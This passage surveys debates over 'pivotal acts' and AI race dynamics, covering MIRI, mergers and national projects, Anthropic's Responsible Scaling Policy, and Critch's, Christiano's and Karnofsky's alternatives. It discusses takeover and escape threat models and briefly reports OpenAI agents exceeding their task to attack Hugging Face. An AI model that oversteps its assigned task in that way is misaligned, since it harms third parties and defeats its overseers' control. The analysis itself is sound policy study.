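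Another commenter disputed the history. In about a decade of regular contact with MIRI's researchers, this person had understood the plan to be alignment research, building up the field and improving the judgement of key decision-makers. The commenter saw advising whoever builds a powerful AI to use it for a pivotal act as very different from planning to take over the world. A third participant recalled conversations at MIRI about melting GPUs, and said that when they suggested using AI to make billions of dollars, the answer was that the act had to be much bigger.

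Dai thought that most of his objections also applied to the later plan for a limited AGI. His point about checking is a serious problem for any project that depends on a lead. Cryptographers have sometimes found flaws in published security proofs only after the whole field had been able to examine them for years. A small team working fast and in secret would have much less help. If each independent reviewer has a 2 percent chance of noticing a particular flaw, ten reviewers have an 18 percent chance of finding it between them, and 300 have a 99.8 percent chance. Real reviewers share blind spots, so large groups do less well than this, but keeping work secret to protect a lead still excludes the people most likely to find a fatal mistake.

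One respondent, who had spent years working towards a limited AGI, still thought a pivotal act could be right. This person believed nobody should build AGI. But if somebody was going to build it anyway, a team with a genuine solution, thorough checks and a decent decision-making process should perhaps go first, even if that meant something like burning all the GPUs. Dai answered that people tend to see themselves as careful and others as reckless. He could not see how a fair process for governing the result would be compatible with speed and secrecy.

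A commenter in the same discussion described MIRI as still working on a pivotal act, in the form of an international ban on AI. That fits Arbital's definition, which never required an AGI. The older kind of act would break the treaty, which forbids members to build the system the act needs. But Scher and colleagues concede that world leaders might suspect a covert ASI project and consider abandoning the treaty to build ASI themselves. Leaders who did so would be in the position MIRI wanted to avoid in 2017, starting a hurried project without knowing how far ahead their rival was.

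## Creating a lead by merger, state programme or alliance

MIRI gave up hope that a careful project would get far enough ahead, but other people have proposed ways to create such a lead. Rivals could agree to stop competing with the project, companies could pool their chips and researchers, or a government could run it, alone or with its allies.

A project can use its lead to slow down and make its system safe, or it can keep going until nobody can resist it, but it can't use the same months for both. A project that is 12 months ahead and spends 9 of them on safety is then 3 months ahead, which may be too little to dominate anybody.

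### OpenAI's promise to stand aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The company feared that the late stages of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that the promise would typically apply once the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

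This lead would give whichever responsible project was in front time for caution, until the next company that had made no such promise caught up. In the earlier illustration, where five rivals arrive at random over five years, the leader has a 33 percent chance of leading by at least a year. The chance rises to 41 percent if one rival stands aside and to 64 percent if three do. One company's promise helps only a little unless others make it too.

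The charter works best when one project is visibly ahead. If three companies are a few weeks apart, all of them could pass the threshold in the same month, and the charter has no rule for which should give way. OpenAI would also decide whether a competitor shared its values, when it had the most to lose by agreeing that it did.

OpenAI's promise to stand aside was still on its website in June 2026. But the new principles it published that April do not mention standing aside, according to Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026). OpenAI has apparently not withdrawn the promise, but the omission is a good reason not to rely on it.

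### What a merger would buy

In 2017, Yudkowsky thought DeepMind was ahead, and wrote that anyone else who wanted an adequate lead would have to overtake it, merge with it, or persuade its head to keep more research private.

The earlier formula for how quickly a poorer rival catches up gives a rough estimate of the lead created by pooling chips. If *k* companies with equal computing power merge, an equal company outside the merger has 1/*k* of the merged project's computing power. The merged project is therefore ahead by ln *k* / ln *r* years, where *r* is again the factor by which the computation needed falls each year.

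| Equal companies merged | Lead if the need falls 3× a year | 10× a year | 16× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 months | 4 months | 3 months |
| 3 | 12 months | 6 months | 5 months |
| 5 | 18 months | 8 months | 7 months |

At tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, even a merger of five companies would create a lead well short of the 15 months in the earlier example. The merged companies' unpublished ideas could add to the lead, and growth in the outsider's stock of chips would reduce it.

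A merger of American companies would do more for the lead over China, because that lead already exists. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said in November 2026 that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Pooling three equal companies would add about six months at the tenfold rate, making the lead 12 to 18 months. That might be enough for the safety work and the pivotal act if China did nothing in response.

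### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers what would change if all Western AGI development moved into one project, probably working closely with the US government. One argument for this is that a country with a big lead has less reason to race, so speeding up early can let it slow down later, when systems pass from human level towards superintelligence and safety work is most valuable. But the note doubts that China would do nothing in response.

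Several things could prevent this from working. China might merge its own projects, perhaps more efficiently, which would restore the old gap or even narrow it. A single Western project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. China might also try to slow it down directly, for example by blockading Taiwan. And if a government had created the project to beat China, politicians would find it hard to pause at the crucial time, however large the lead. This last problem is especially serious because the argument for funding the project is also an argument against using the lead to be cautious.

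A single project could be more or less secure than several. It would have fewer systems to protect and more help from government, but it would also be a more attractive target, and attempts at theft might start earlier. Forethought thinks a single project might do more to keep dangerous models from weaker actors than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have an even stronger motive if there were only one project.

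Forethought's main worry is concentrated power. Without competitors, a project has little commercial reason to sell its best systems, and few outside experts could notice if somebody had secretly trained its AI to serve a small group. The project could let many companies adapt and sell its models, and the law could limit what it may do, but a powerful enough project could ignore such rules more easily than it could abolish competitors. Forethought thinks centralising would probably do more harm than good, though it is very unsure and warns against being confident that centralising would be good.

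### The danger of starting another project

In 2017 Yudkowsky warned about an earlier stage, when somebody tries to create the leading project. He thought a new project started by a rich person, an organisation or a government would almost always underestimate how hard alignment is. In his view, people with ordinary caution can't easily recognise someone who understands the problem more deeply, so they hire the wrong leaders and don't notice what they are missing.

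He could imagine one respected project that good researchers would join and others would think it unwise to compete with. But he thought that putting such a project under trustworthy command would be extremely difficult, and that failed attempts could create even worse competitors. In the earlier illustration, if a programme meant to replace five rivals instead adds a sixth, the leader's chance of a clear year falls from 33 percent to 26 percent.

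The warning applies less to a merger that closes the separate projects, because it leaves fewer competitors. A state programme that hires staff away from companies while they keep operating is much closer to what he feared.

### A national project and a coalition of democracies

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for AGI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) describes support for such a race as one of two opposing views about superintelligence. Supporters believe a US-led effort would develop superintelligence first and use its advantage to protect liberal democracy from authoritarian states armed with AI. They think the race is inevitable and that relying on international cooperation may be naive.

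Aschenbrenner, one of the best-known supporters, expects countries that have superintelligence to "wield complete dominance over those who don't", so he thinks the United States must not come second. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to gain military superiority, and hoped for an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, leaving the United States without an equal rival.

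The coalition would have a lead over authoritarian states, and "eternal" suggests that this lead should never end. Its purpose is mainly dominance. MIRI wanted the leading project to hand over the larger decisions, whereas a coalition that wants permanent superiority has to keep improving its own systems. It could also extend its lead by slowing its rivals, and Amodei still supports controls on exports to China.

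Katzke and Futerman point out that such a lead is decisive only if the advantage arrives suddenly and is great enough to stop a nuclear power from retaliating. If AI improves military power gradually, other states can develop their own systems and stay roughly level. But sudden progress is also when a developer is most likely to lose control of its system, so a coalition would have the least time for safety when being first mattered most.

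### Whether a state race defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind racing for the sake of argument and conclude that racing is self-defeating. If superintelligence gives its owner a decisive military advantage, and governments know this and care about survival, every rival must see an American project as a threat to its existence. A rival might then attack data centres and chip factories before the project succeeded, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited.

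They see three ways for a racing state to avoid this danger:

- its rivals don't understand what superintelligence would mean, which contradicts the assumptions;
- it keeps the project secret, which is probably impossible at that scale;
- its rivals think they can still win, which requires a close race.

The risk of attack is a serious problem for any plan that needs a lead, because rivals have more reason to attack a project the further ahead it appears to be. A visible 15-month lead might therefore be less useful than a six-month lead that rivals did not fear.

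Even if the state avoided war, it could lose control of its superintelligence. If it kept control, the few people in charge would have as much power over their own citizens as over foreign enemies. Katzke and Futerman think this would probably undermine the liberal democracy the project was supposed to defend.

They therefore describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it believed the other would. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side prefers to race whatever the other does. Made-up values for one country's outcomes show the difference.

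| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + 1, so the country should hold back if *p* is above one half. If falling behind were worth −2 instead of 0, *p* would have to be above three quarters. If winning alone were worth 5 instead of 3, the country should always race. Inspections can raise *p*, but they can't help if a government believes that winning alone is better than mutual restraint.

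Amodei appears to hold a similar view about pausing. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for slower development but rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He also thinks developers can make the technology safe. Someone who agrees with him about safety will value winning more than Katzke and Futerman do.

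Another reply is that governments may not attack. Wildeford and Delaney doubted that states would carry out threats of sabotage, and the Soviet Union responded to the Manhattan Project with spies and its own bomb programme. But the Soviet Union was then fighting on the same side as the United States, so the precedent is weak. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would also worsen tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war, even if no state deliberately attacked an AI project.

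Verification may be harder than Katzke and Futerman suppose. They argue that a superintelligence project would be separate from the wider economy and that inspectors could easily tell it from civilian AI. But in 2026, the leading AI companies sell their models to the public and use the same models to speed up their own research. An inspector who found a large training run would have trouble telling whether it was for a product or a bid for dominance.

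Governments could also share one project. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers how desirable this would be and what the best version might look like, though Forethought describes most of the series as unfinished work that it doesn't plan to continue. If China were a member, the project's lead would be over smaller states and private developers, which have much less power than China to attack it. The members would still have to agree on when to slow down and who controls the result.

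### Anthropic's lead condition

Anthropic has made one of its safety commitments depend on being ahead, though it doesn't propose a pivotal act. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It "implicitly" required Anthropic to pause training temporarily if its models outgrew its safety procedures.

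Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, sets two conditions for the promise. Anthropic must have, or be about to have, a "highly capable" model, defined in that version as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. It must also have "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". If both conditions are met, Anthropic would require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and would delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

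The appendix that contains this promise also covers the case where competitors are careful. Together the two promises leave a gap.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | To delay until it can argue that the risk is contained, or the lead is gone |
| Every close competitor has strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, delaying if necessary |
| At least one close competitor is careless | No delay |

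The last situation is the one that worried MIRI, and the record since 2023 suggests that it is the most likely. The next company usually catches up within a few months, so Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence that no competitor is about to. Any delay could also last only while Anthropic's lead remained significant. If Anthropic were 103 days ahead, as OpenAI was with GPT-5, and counted a 30-day lead as significant, it could wait about ten weeks before the promise expired.

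Anthropic's reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. If it paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It noted that this had not yet happened. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, gives another reason, which is that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

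The first reason resembles MIRI's belief that a careful project loses a close race, but Anthropic treats the lack of a lead as a reason to continue. The incentive problem may also return in another form, since a company that wants to continue now has an incentive to believe that its rivals are close.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. But he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone. In the comments, one reader quoted an earlier promise to delay development "if needed" and thought it would be strange if this had silently excluded cases where other companies didn't delay.

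In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic had broken promises that people relied on, which makes later agreements between companies and with governments harder. He gave the company credit for admitting the change in advance. His follow-up described the new policy as a plan that Anthropic can change at any time, so outsiders have to trust its judgement. Trust matters here because the promise to match careful competitors works only if companies believe one another's safety claims.

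The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* keeps the lead condition but adds that the company would strongly consider pausing in other cases. In November Anthropic did something close to that, delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. At the rate of progress METR measured, six weeks corresponds to about 3 points on Epoch AI's index, more than the gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models in September. So Anthropic delayed without a long lead, which is better evidence of caution than the policy's wording. But the delay was voluntary, and the policy would not stop the company from choosing differently next time.

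Amodei also thinks a company can use its lead to set an example that others copy, because job candidates and customers prefer responsible companies. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He says the example still works, though less powerfully, when the company setting it is not in front. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and thinks even the best current practices are woefully inadequate.

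## Plans that need no single leader

Anthropic's policy, the proposed mergers and the national projects all depend on someone careful being in the lead. Other writers have looked for ways to end the danger without such a leader. Their plans divide the work among many developers and governments, so each plan has to succeed even if one of them refuses to take part or cheats.

### What the intention does

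In the first of two essays from 2022, Andrew Critch argued against a view he had heard from dozens of people, that the first group to build a safe AGI should use it to destroy everybody else's hardware, because other projects could still build an unsafe one. Critch shared the worry about other projects, but he thought an AGI company doesn't have to do everything itself. Well before it has AGI, it will probably develop other surprising abilities, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible. Those outsiders can then help to bring in regulation.

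He also thought the plan would do harm long before anyone carried it out. A company that plans to shut its rivals down by force, through hacking, chip-destroying robots or threats, has to hire people who will tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. Other institutions won't want to work with it. As the company grows, its staff will start to suspect one another of disloyalty to the plan. Once it has a powerful system, they will feel pressure to use that system before competitors can defend themselves.

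Rivals would also hear of the plan from people who changed jobs, since companies that hire as fast as the leading laboratories have could hardly keep it secret. The rivals would then fear for their property and perhaps their lives, and race harder.

Critch thought humanity should develop some hardware-destroying tools, such as devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, for emergencies like an AGI that has escaped onto the internet. But he objected to AGI companies being the ones who plan to build them.

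One commenter doubted that the intention would matter much, since companies already have plenty of reasons to race. Companies do race for commercial reasons, but expecting an attack gives a company and its government a different kind of reason to hurry.

### Wentworth's reply

The alignment researcher John Wentworth was sceptical, pointing out that frightening demonstrations had not led governments to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. He considered viruses the easier case because everybody knows what a plague looks like and nobody stands to make a fortune from the research, whereas the worst problems in AI are hard to notice and the commercial incentive is enormous.

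Wentworth mainly complained that Critch had listed the costs of aiming for a unilateral act without comparing it to the alternative. Wentworth thought that aiming for one raised the chance of success by several orders of magnitude, even after allowing for how others would react. Critch answered that Wentworth was still judging the act apart from the intentions that lead up to it. Yudkowsky challenged Critch to get gain-of-function research banned before proposing anything harder. Critch conceded that an outside observer might bet on Yudkowsky's side, but saw no use in giving up on mainstream institutions.

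A small calculation shows why the two sides could not agree. Let *b* be the chance that things go well if no company plans a unilateral act. Suppose that planning one lowers this chance by *c* whenever the act doesn't succeed, and that the act succeeds with probability *u*. Planning it helps only if

*u* > *c* / (1 − *b* + *c*)

If *b* is 30 percent and the fear and racing lower it by 10 points, the act needs more than a 12.5 percent chance of success. If *b* is 2 percent and they lower it by 1 point, a chance of about 1 percent is enough. People who think humanity is nearly doomed therefore have much less to lose by trying than people with moderate hopes. But *u* also depends on the lead, since a project whose rivals are weeks behind is much less likely to complete the act than one with a two-year lead. Wentworth's argument therefore weakens as developers draw level.

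Governments have also done a little better than he expected. In the summer of 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because officials judged that it had similar capabilities. This is close to what Critch predicted, since officials acted after companies had built something that alarmed them. However, they restricted who could use the models and did not stop anyone from building stronger ones.

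Another commenter proposed a contract among developers. Signatories would stop work if the first developer to build AGI asked them to, and that developer would treat them well in return. It would then have to stop only those who had refused to sign or had broken the contract. This would help a great deal if the contract held, but a signatory a few days behind would be most tempted to break it just when it was due to take effect.

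### A process in place of an act

Critch agreed that humanity needs to change direction sharply. In his second essay he called the change a "pivotal outcome" and argued that many people and institutions could bring it about through a "pivotal process". His example was an immune system against rogue AI, consisting of a much more secure internet and a network of electromagnetic-pulse emitters that can physically shut down any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI agents. It would be a pivotal act if one company imposed this system on the world, but a pivotal process if several companies and states designed the emitters, built them and installed them in their own territories.

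He thought the process would be safer because the world would change piece by piece, and easier because nobody would be constantly alarming everyone else. He admitted that it requires people to solve many coordination problems and did not predict that they would.

Yudkowsky asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He thought the plan sounded less frightening than burning all GPUs only because its steps were vague.

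As his questions suggest, one country that refused the emitters and had enough chips could host the project that the network exists to stop. The others would have to tolerate this or use force, as they would under MIRI's proposed halt. Spreading the work does not do away with force, but it does change who decides whether to use it and how many people have agreed to the rules beforehand, which affects both legitimacy and the fear that drives racing.

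A different commenter worried that extra steps and participants would hide mistakes and slow down the most careful projects. He compared this to American regulators' ban on unapproved COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, which prevented some harm from bad tests but caused much more by leaving people untested. He also argued that even someone who sees only a 10 percent chance of needing a pivotal act should not want the subject to become taboo. That is a good reason for researchers to keep studying such acts in public, though not for a company to plan one.

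Adding participants makes a plan more fragile when all of them must succeed, but less fragile when any one success is enough. If ten countries must all do their part and each has a 90 percent chance of doing so, the plan works 35 percent of the time. If ten independent measures each have only a 10 percent chance of being enough alone, at least one works 65 percent of the time. A worldwide network of emitters is closer to the first case, while better computer security is mostly like the second, because each repaired flaw helps regardless of what anyone else does.

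### Many aligned systems

Paul Christiano's alternative does not rely on any single network. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to the essay "AGI Ruin", in which Yudkowsky rejected weak pivotal acts, Christiano called the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided. He thought aligned AI systems could shorten the dangerous period by advancing alignment research, demonstrating convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and using up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. Free energy here can be understood as easy opportunities, such as computers with known security flaws or profitable work that nobody has yet automated. If aligned systems have already fixed the flaws and taken the work, a rogue system has less to seize.

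This picture depends on gradual progress. Christiano expected that before anyone had an AI able to overpower humanity with nanotechnology, weaker systems would either have killed people in more boring ways or have radically advanced human research. The first system able to carry out Yudkowsky's example would therefore have no decisive lead, because many other powerful AIs would already exist.

Christiano also expected AI to be useful for alignment before it became catastrophically dangerous. He thought that by the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it could also greatly accelerate alignment research. Yudkowsky doubted that people could check an AI's alignment proposals, but Christiano replied that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field.

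Faster research does not by itself solve the timing problem, though. If a project needs 12 months for safety work and a rival is 3 months behind, doubling the speed of both safety and capabilities research cuts these to 6 months and 6 weeks. The project still needs four times as long as it has. Alignment research would have to speed up more than capabilities research, and one reviewer of the dispute suspected it would speed up less. It may be much easier to state a precise goal for making AI more capable than for making it aligned, so developers could train AI more effectively for capabilities research.

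Having several careful developers can help here if they share their safety work. If 4 of the 12 months of work must be done in sequence and five companies can divide the rest evenly, they could finish in 5.6 months instead of each spending 12. A lone leader that keeps its work secret gives up this advantage.

Christiano stated most of his disagreements without arguing for them, and he did not work out how easy defence has to be. Suppose aligned systems run on 95 percent of the world's AI chips and unaligned ones on 5 percent. The defenders then have 19 times the computing power and can hold out as long as attackers don't get more than 19 times as much effect from each chip as defenders do. This condition may well hold for hacking, since defenders can search their own software for flaws first. It may not hold for an engineered disease, which a small group might release and billions of people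 would need protection from. Attackers can also choose the field that favours them most, so defenders have to be prepared in all of them.

In Christiano's picture, the world can survive a defector releasing an unaligned AI if that AI has only a small share of computing power and no kind of attack takes far fewer resources than defending against it. Yudkowsky's plan assumes that one such release by a capable actor would be fatal. Neither has shown how the balance between attack and defence falls, but on either view a company that released strong defensive tools early would improve the odds.

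Christiano also objected that an AI company acting alone would need overwhelming power to restrict everyone's computers. That power would also let it dictate a new world order, so existing states would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. He thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how strongly governments would respond. Christiano was not very hopeful about ordinary policy, but he put its chance of success above the very low chance of survival that Yudkowsky gave humanity. He thought an agreement not to build powerful AI would be difficult because coordination had often failed even when the stakes were clear and the temptation to defect was much weaker. COVID had also made him less confident that humanity would respond well.

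### A careful developer among several

Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, considered what a careful developer should do while others are close behind. He compared the situation to a race through a minefield where any mine could kill all the runners. A developer that hurries may set one off, but if it waits, a less careful developer may do so.

Karnofsky divided developers and governments into the cautious and the incautious. He hoped that the cautious ones, taken together, would always be able to contain the others, either by stopping them from deploying misaligned systems or by stopping those systems from causing a catastrophe. No single member of the group needs to be ahead of everyone, but the group as a whole does. He suggested six things its members could do:

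- put more effort into alignment than customers demand;
- measure how dangerous AI systems are and show others the results;
- make deals or merge to avoid racing one another;
- share safety methods widely, demonstrations of dangerous abilities selectively, and model weights not at all;
- help governments to find and stop dangerous projects anywhere in the world;
- deploy systems quickly once they are safe, so that dangerous ones face stronger opposition.

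Some of these conflict. A demonstration that frightens a government can also show an incautious company what is possible and what to aim for. A merger or a deal to slow down can break competition law. The margin for error is also small. Karnofsky imagined a case where alignment is easy and a safe system takes only 10 percent more effort than a dangerous one. He still found the situation nerve-racking because so many developers might skip the extra work.

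His answer to the defector develops in stages. The leading companies promise not to build or deploy systems that fail certain tests for danger. New companies then feel pressure from employees and investors to promise the same, and eventually governments write the tests into law and treaties. If a project still refuses, states could respond as they have to nuclear programmes, with sanctions, cyberattacks or even military strikes.

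The early stages have proved weaker than he hoped, and he himself defended Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause.

In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Karnofsky also rejected the common view that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone would like to slow down but feels forced to race. If he was right, inspections alone would not have been enough, and somebody would have had to persuade or compel the developers who preferred to race. He thought humanity was handling AGI about as badly as possible, yet gave roughly even odds that things would go well even if it stayed reckless.

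### Calls for a slower pace

A year later, the AI industry was describing its own situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing consensus among AI developers that progress might soon require a slowdown, but that no lab could risk slowing down alone.

That week, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It launched with 1,134 signatures, some of them from chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. It soon had more than 1,200. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. According to The Decoder's *Frontier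 AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they reasoned that no company or country can slow progress alone.

The open letter from frontier lab employees did not yet ask anyone to slow down. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz endorsed its request for tools and said he would go somewhat further. The letter imposes no limits, so nobody can defect from it. If the tools included ways of checking what others are training, they would make it easier to catch defectors from a later agreement.

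In an essay that month, Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, made a more specific proposal. They called for a deal among all the major powers, with a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, to delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* reported that they wanted several companies in several countries to develop it slowly, over perhaps a decade instead of one year. Unlike MIRI's proposed treaty, which would halt the work, this deal would let it continue at a pace that researchers and governments could keep up with.

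Kokotajlo wanted companies to be open about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders could check their work. MIRI, by contrast, had wanted research to be closed. In Kokotajlo's earlier model, one project pulled ahead by hoarding innovations, so publishing them removes that source of a lead. It also gives every method to anyone who has not joined the agreement. A cheat would then mostly need chips, so the agreement would depend heavily on inspectors knowing where the chips are.

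Suppose the deal stretches one year of progress over ten, and a company secretly works at full speed for three months before inspectors catch it. It makes three months of progress while the others make about nine days of progress. Its lead of 2.7 months is within the range of leads that companies have had since 2025. But if superintelligence is only a year away at full speed, the company has covered a quarter of the distance. The others would need more than two years to catch up at the agreed pace, so they would have to shut the project down or abandon the deal.

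### Amodei's three steps

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to improve models' capabilities more slowly, so that work on preventing risks could keep up. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and in July a group of OpenAI's agents had gone well beyond their assigned task and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months, more powerful misaligned agents could create lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

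The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the co-founder's plan. Each leading company would first give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He did not want anyone to stop training models.

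Amodei hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability. Yudkowsky wanted a lead of about that length in 2017, but under this plan every participant would get the extra time and nobody would have to be ahead. How much companies would have to slow down depends on how near the critical level is. The following calculation assumes it is 6 to 12 months away, like the damage Amodei warned of.

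| Extra time wanted | Critical level 6 months away | Critical level 12 months away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | A third of full speed | Half of full speed |
| 2 years | A fifth of full speed | A third of full speed |

A slowdown confined to democratic countries has a stricter limit, because Amodei insists that China must not overtake them. If the Americans are *L* months ahead and China doesn't slow down, they can delay by at most *L* months in total before China catches up. Amodei estimates the lead at 6 to 12 months, so the delay would at best reach the bottom of his target. A longer slowdown requires either China's agreement or measures that hold China back, such as the chip restrictions and action against distillation that he supports. Chinese developers also learn from American models, so slower American progress might slow them too, which would allow a somewhat longer delay.

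Inside the democratic group, a company could defect by refusing evaluators or by hiding its fastest research from them. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk, who endorsed the essay, thought research itself was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. A company that did this could still race in private, and outsiders would have even less idea of who was ahead. Evaluators with real access to training could detect such a race, which is a strong reason for Amodei to have put them first.

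Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to the industry policing itself. He agreed that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. He wanted regulation to change the incentives. His suspicion has some basis whatever Amodei's motives are, since a slowdown that applies equally to everyone keeps the companies in their current order. Those behind would gain the most by breaking the slowdown.

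### What anyone had agreed to

Anthropic adopted the first step on its own, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Musk and Hassabis expressed support but made no commitment. The evaluators check and report, so the two pledges make later limits easier to enforce but don't limit how fast either company trains stronger models.

Governments reacted badly to the September essay. Alberto's newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that President Trump refused a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's leadership dismissed the call as a "Cold War playbook", and the state-run Global Times described it as an attempt to shut China out of AI governance. Amodei's support for chip restrictions made China's response predictable, since he was asking China to slow down while trying to keep it behind.

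In November, Amodei was still proposing principles for legislation, alongside voluntary steps by Anthropic. Mowshowitz describes the principles as five elements that Amodei considers the minimum for an effective law, and says he opposes a broad federal law that would override stricter state rules. Anthropic's training delay that month slowed one company, but its competitors had not promised to wait.
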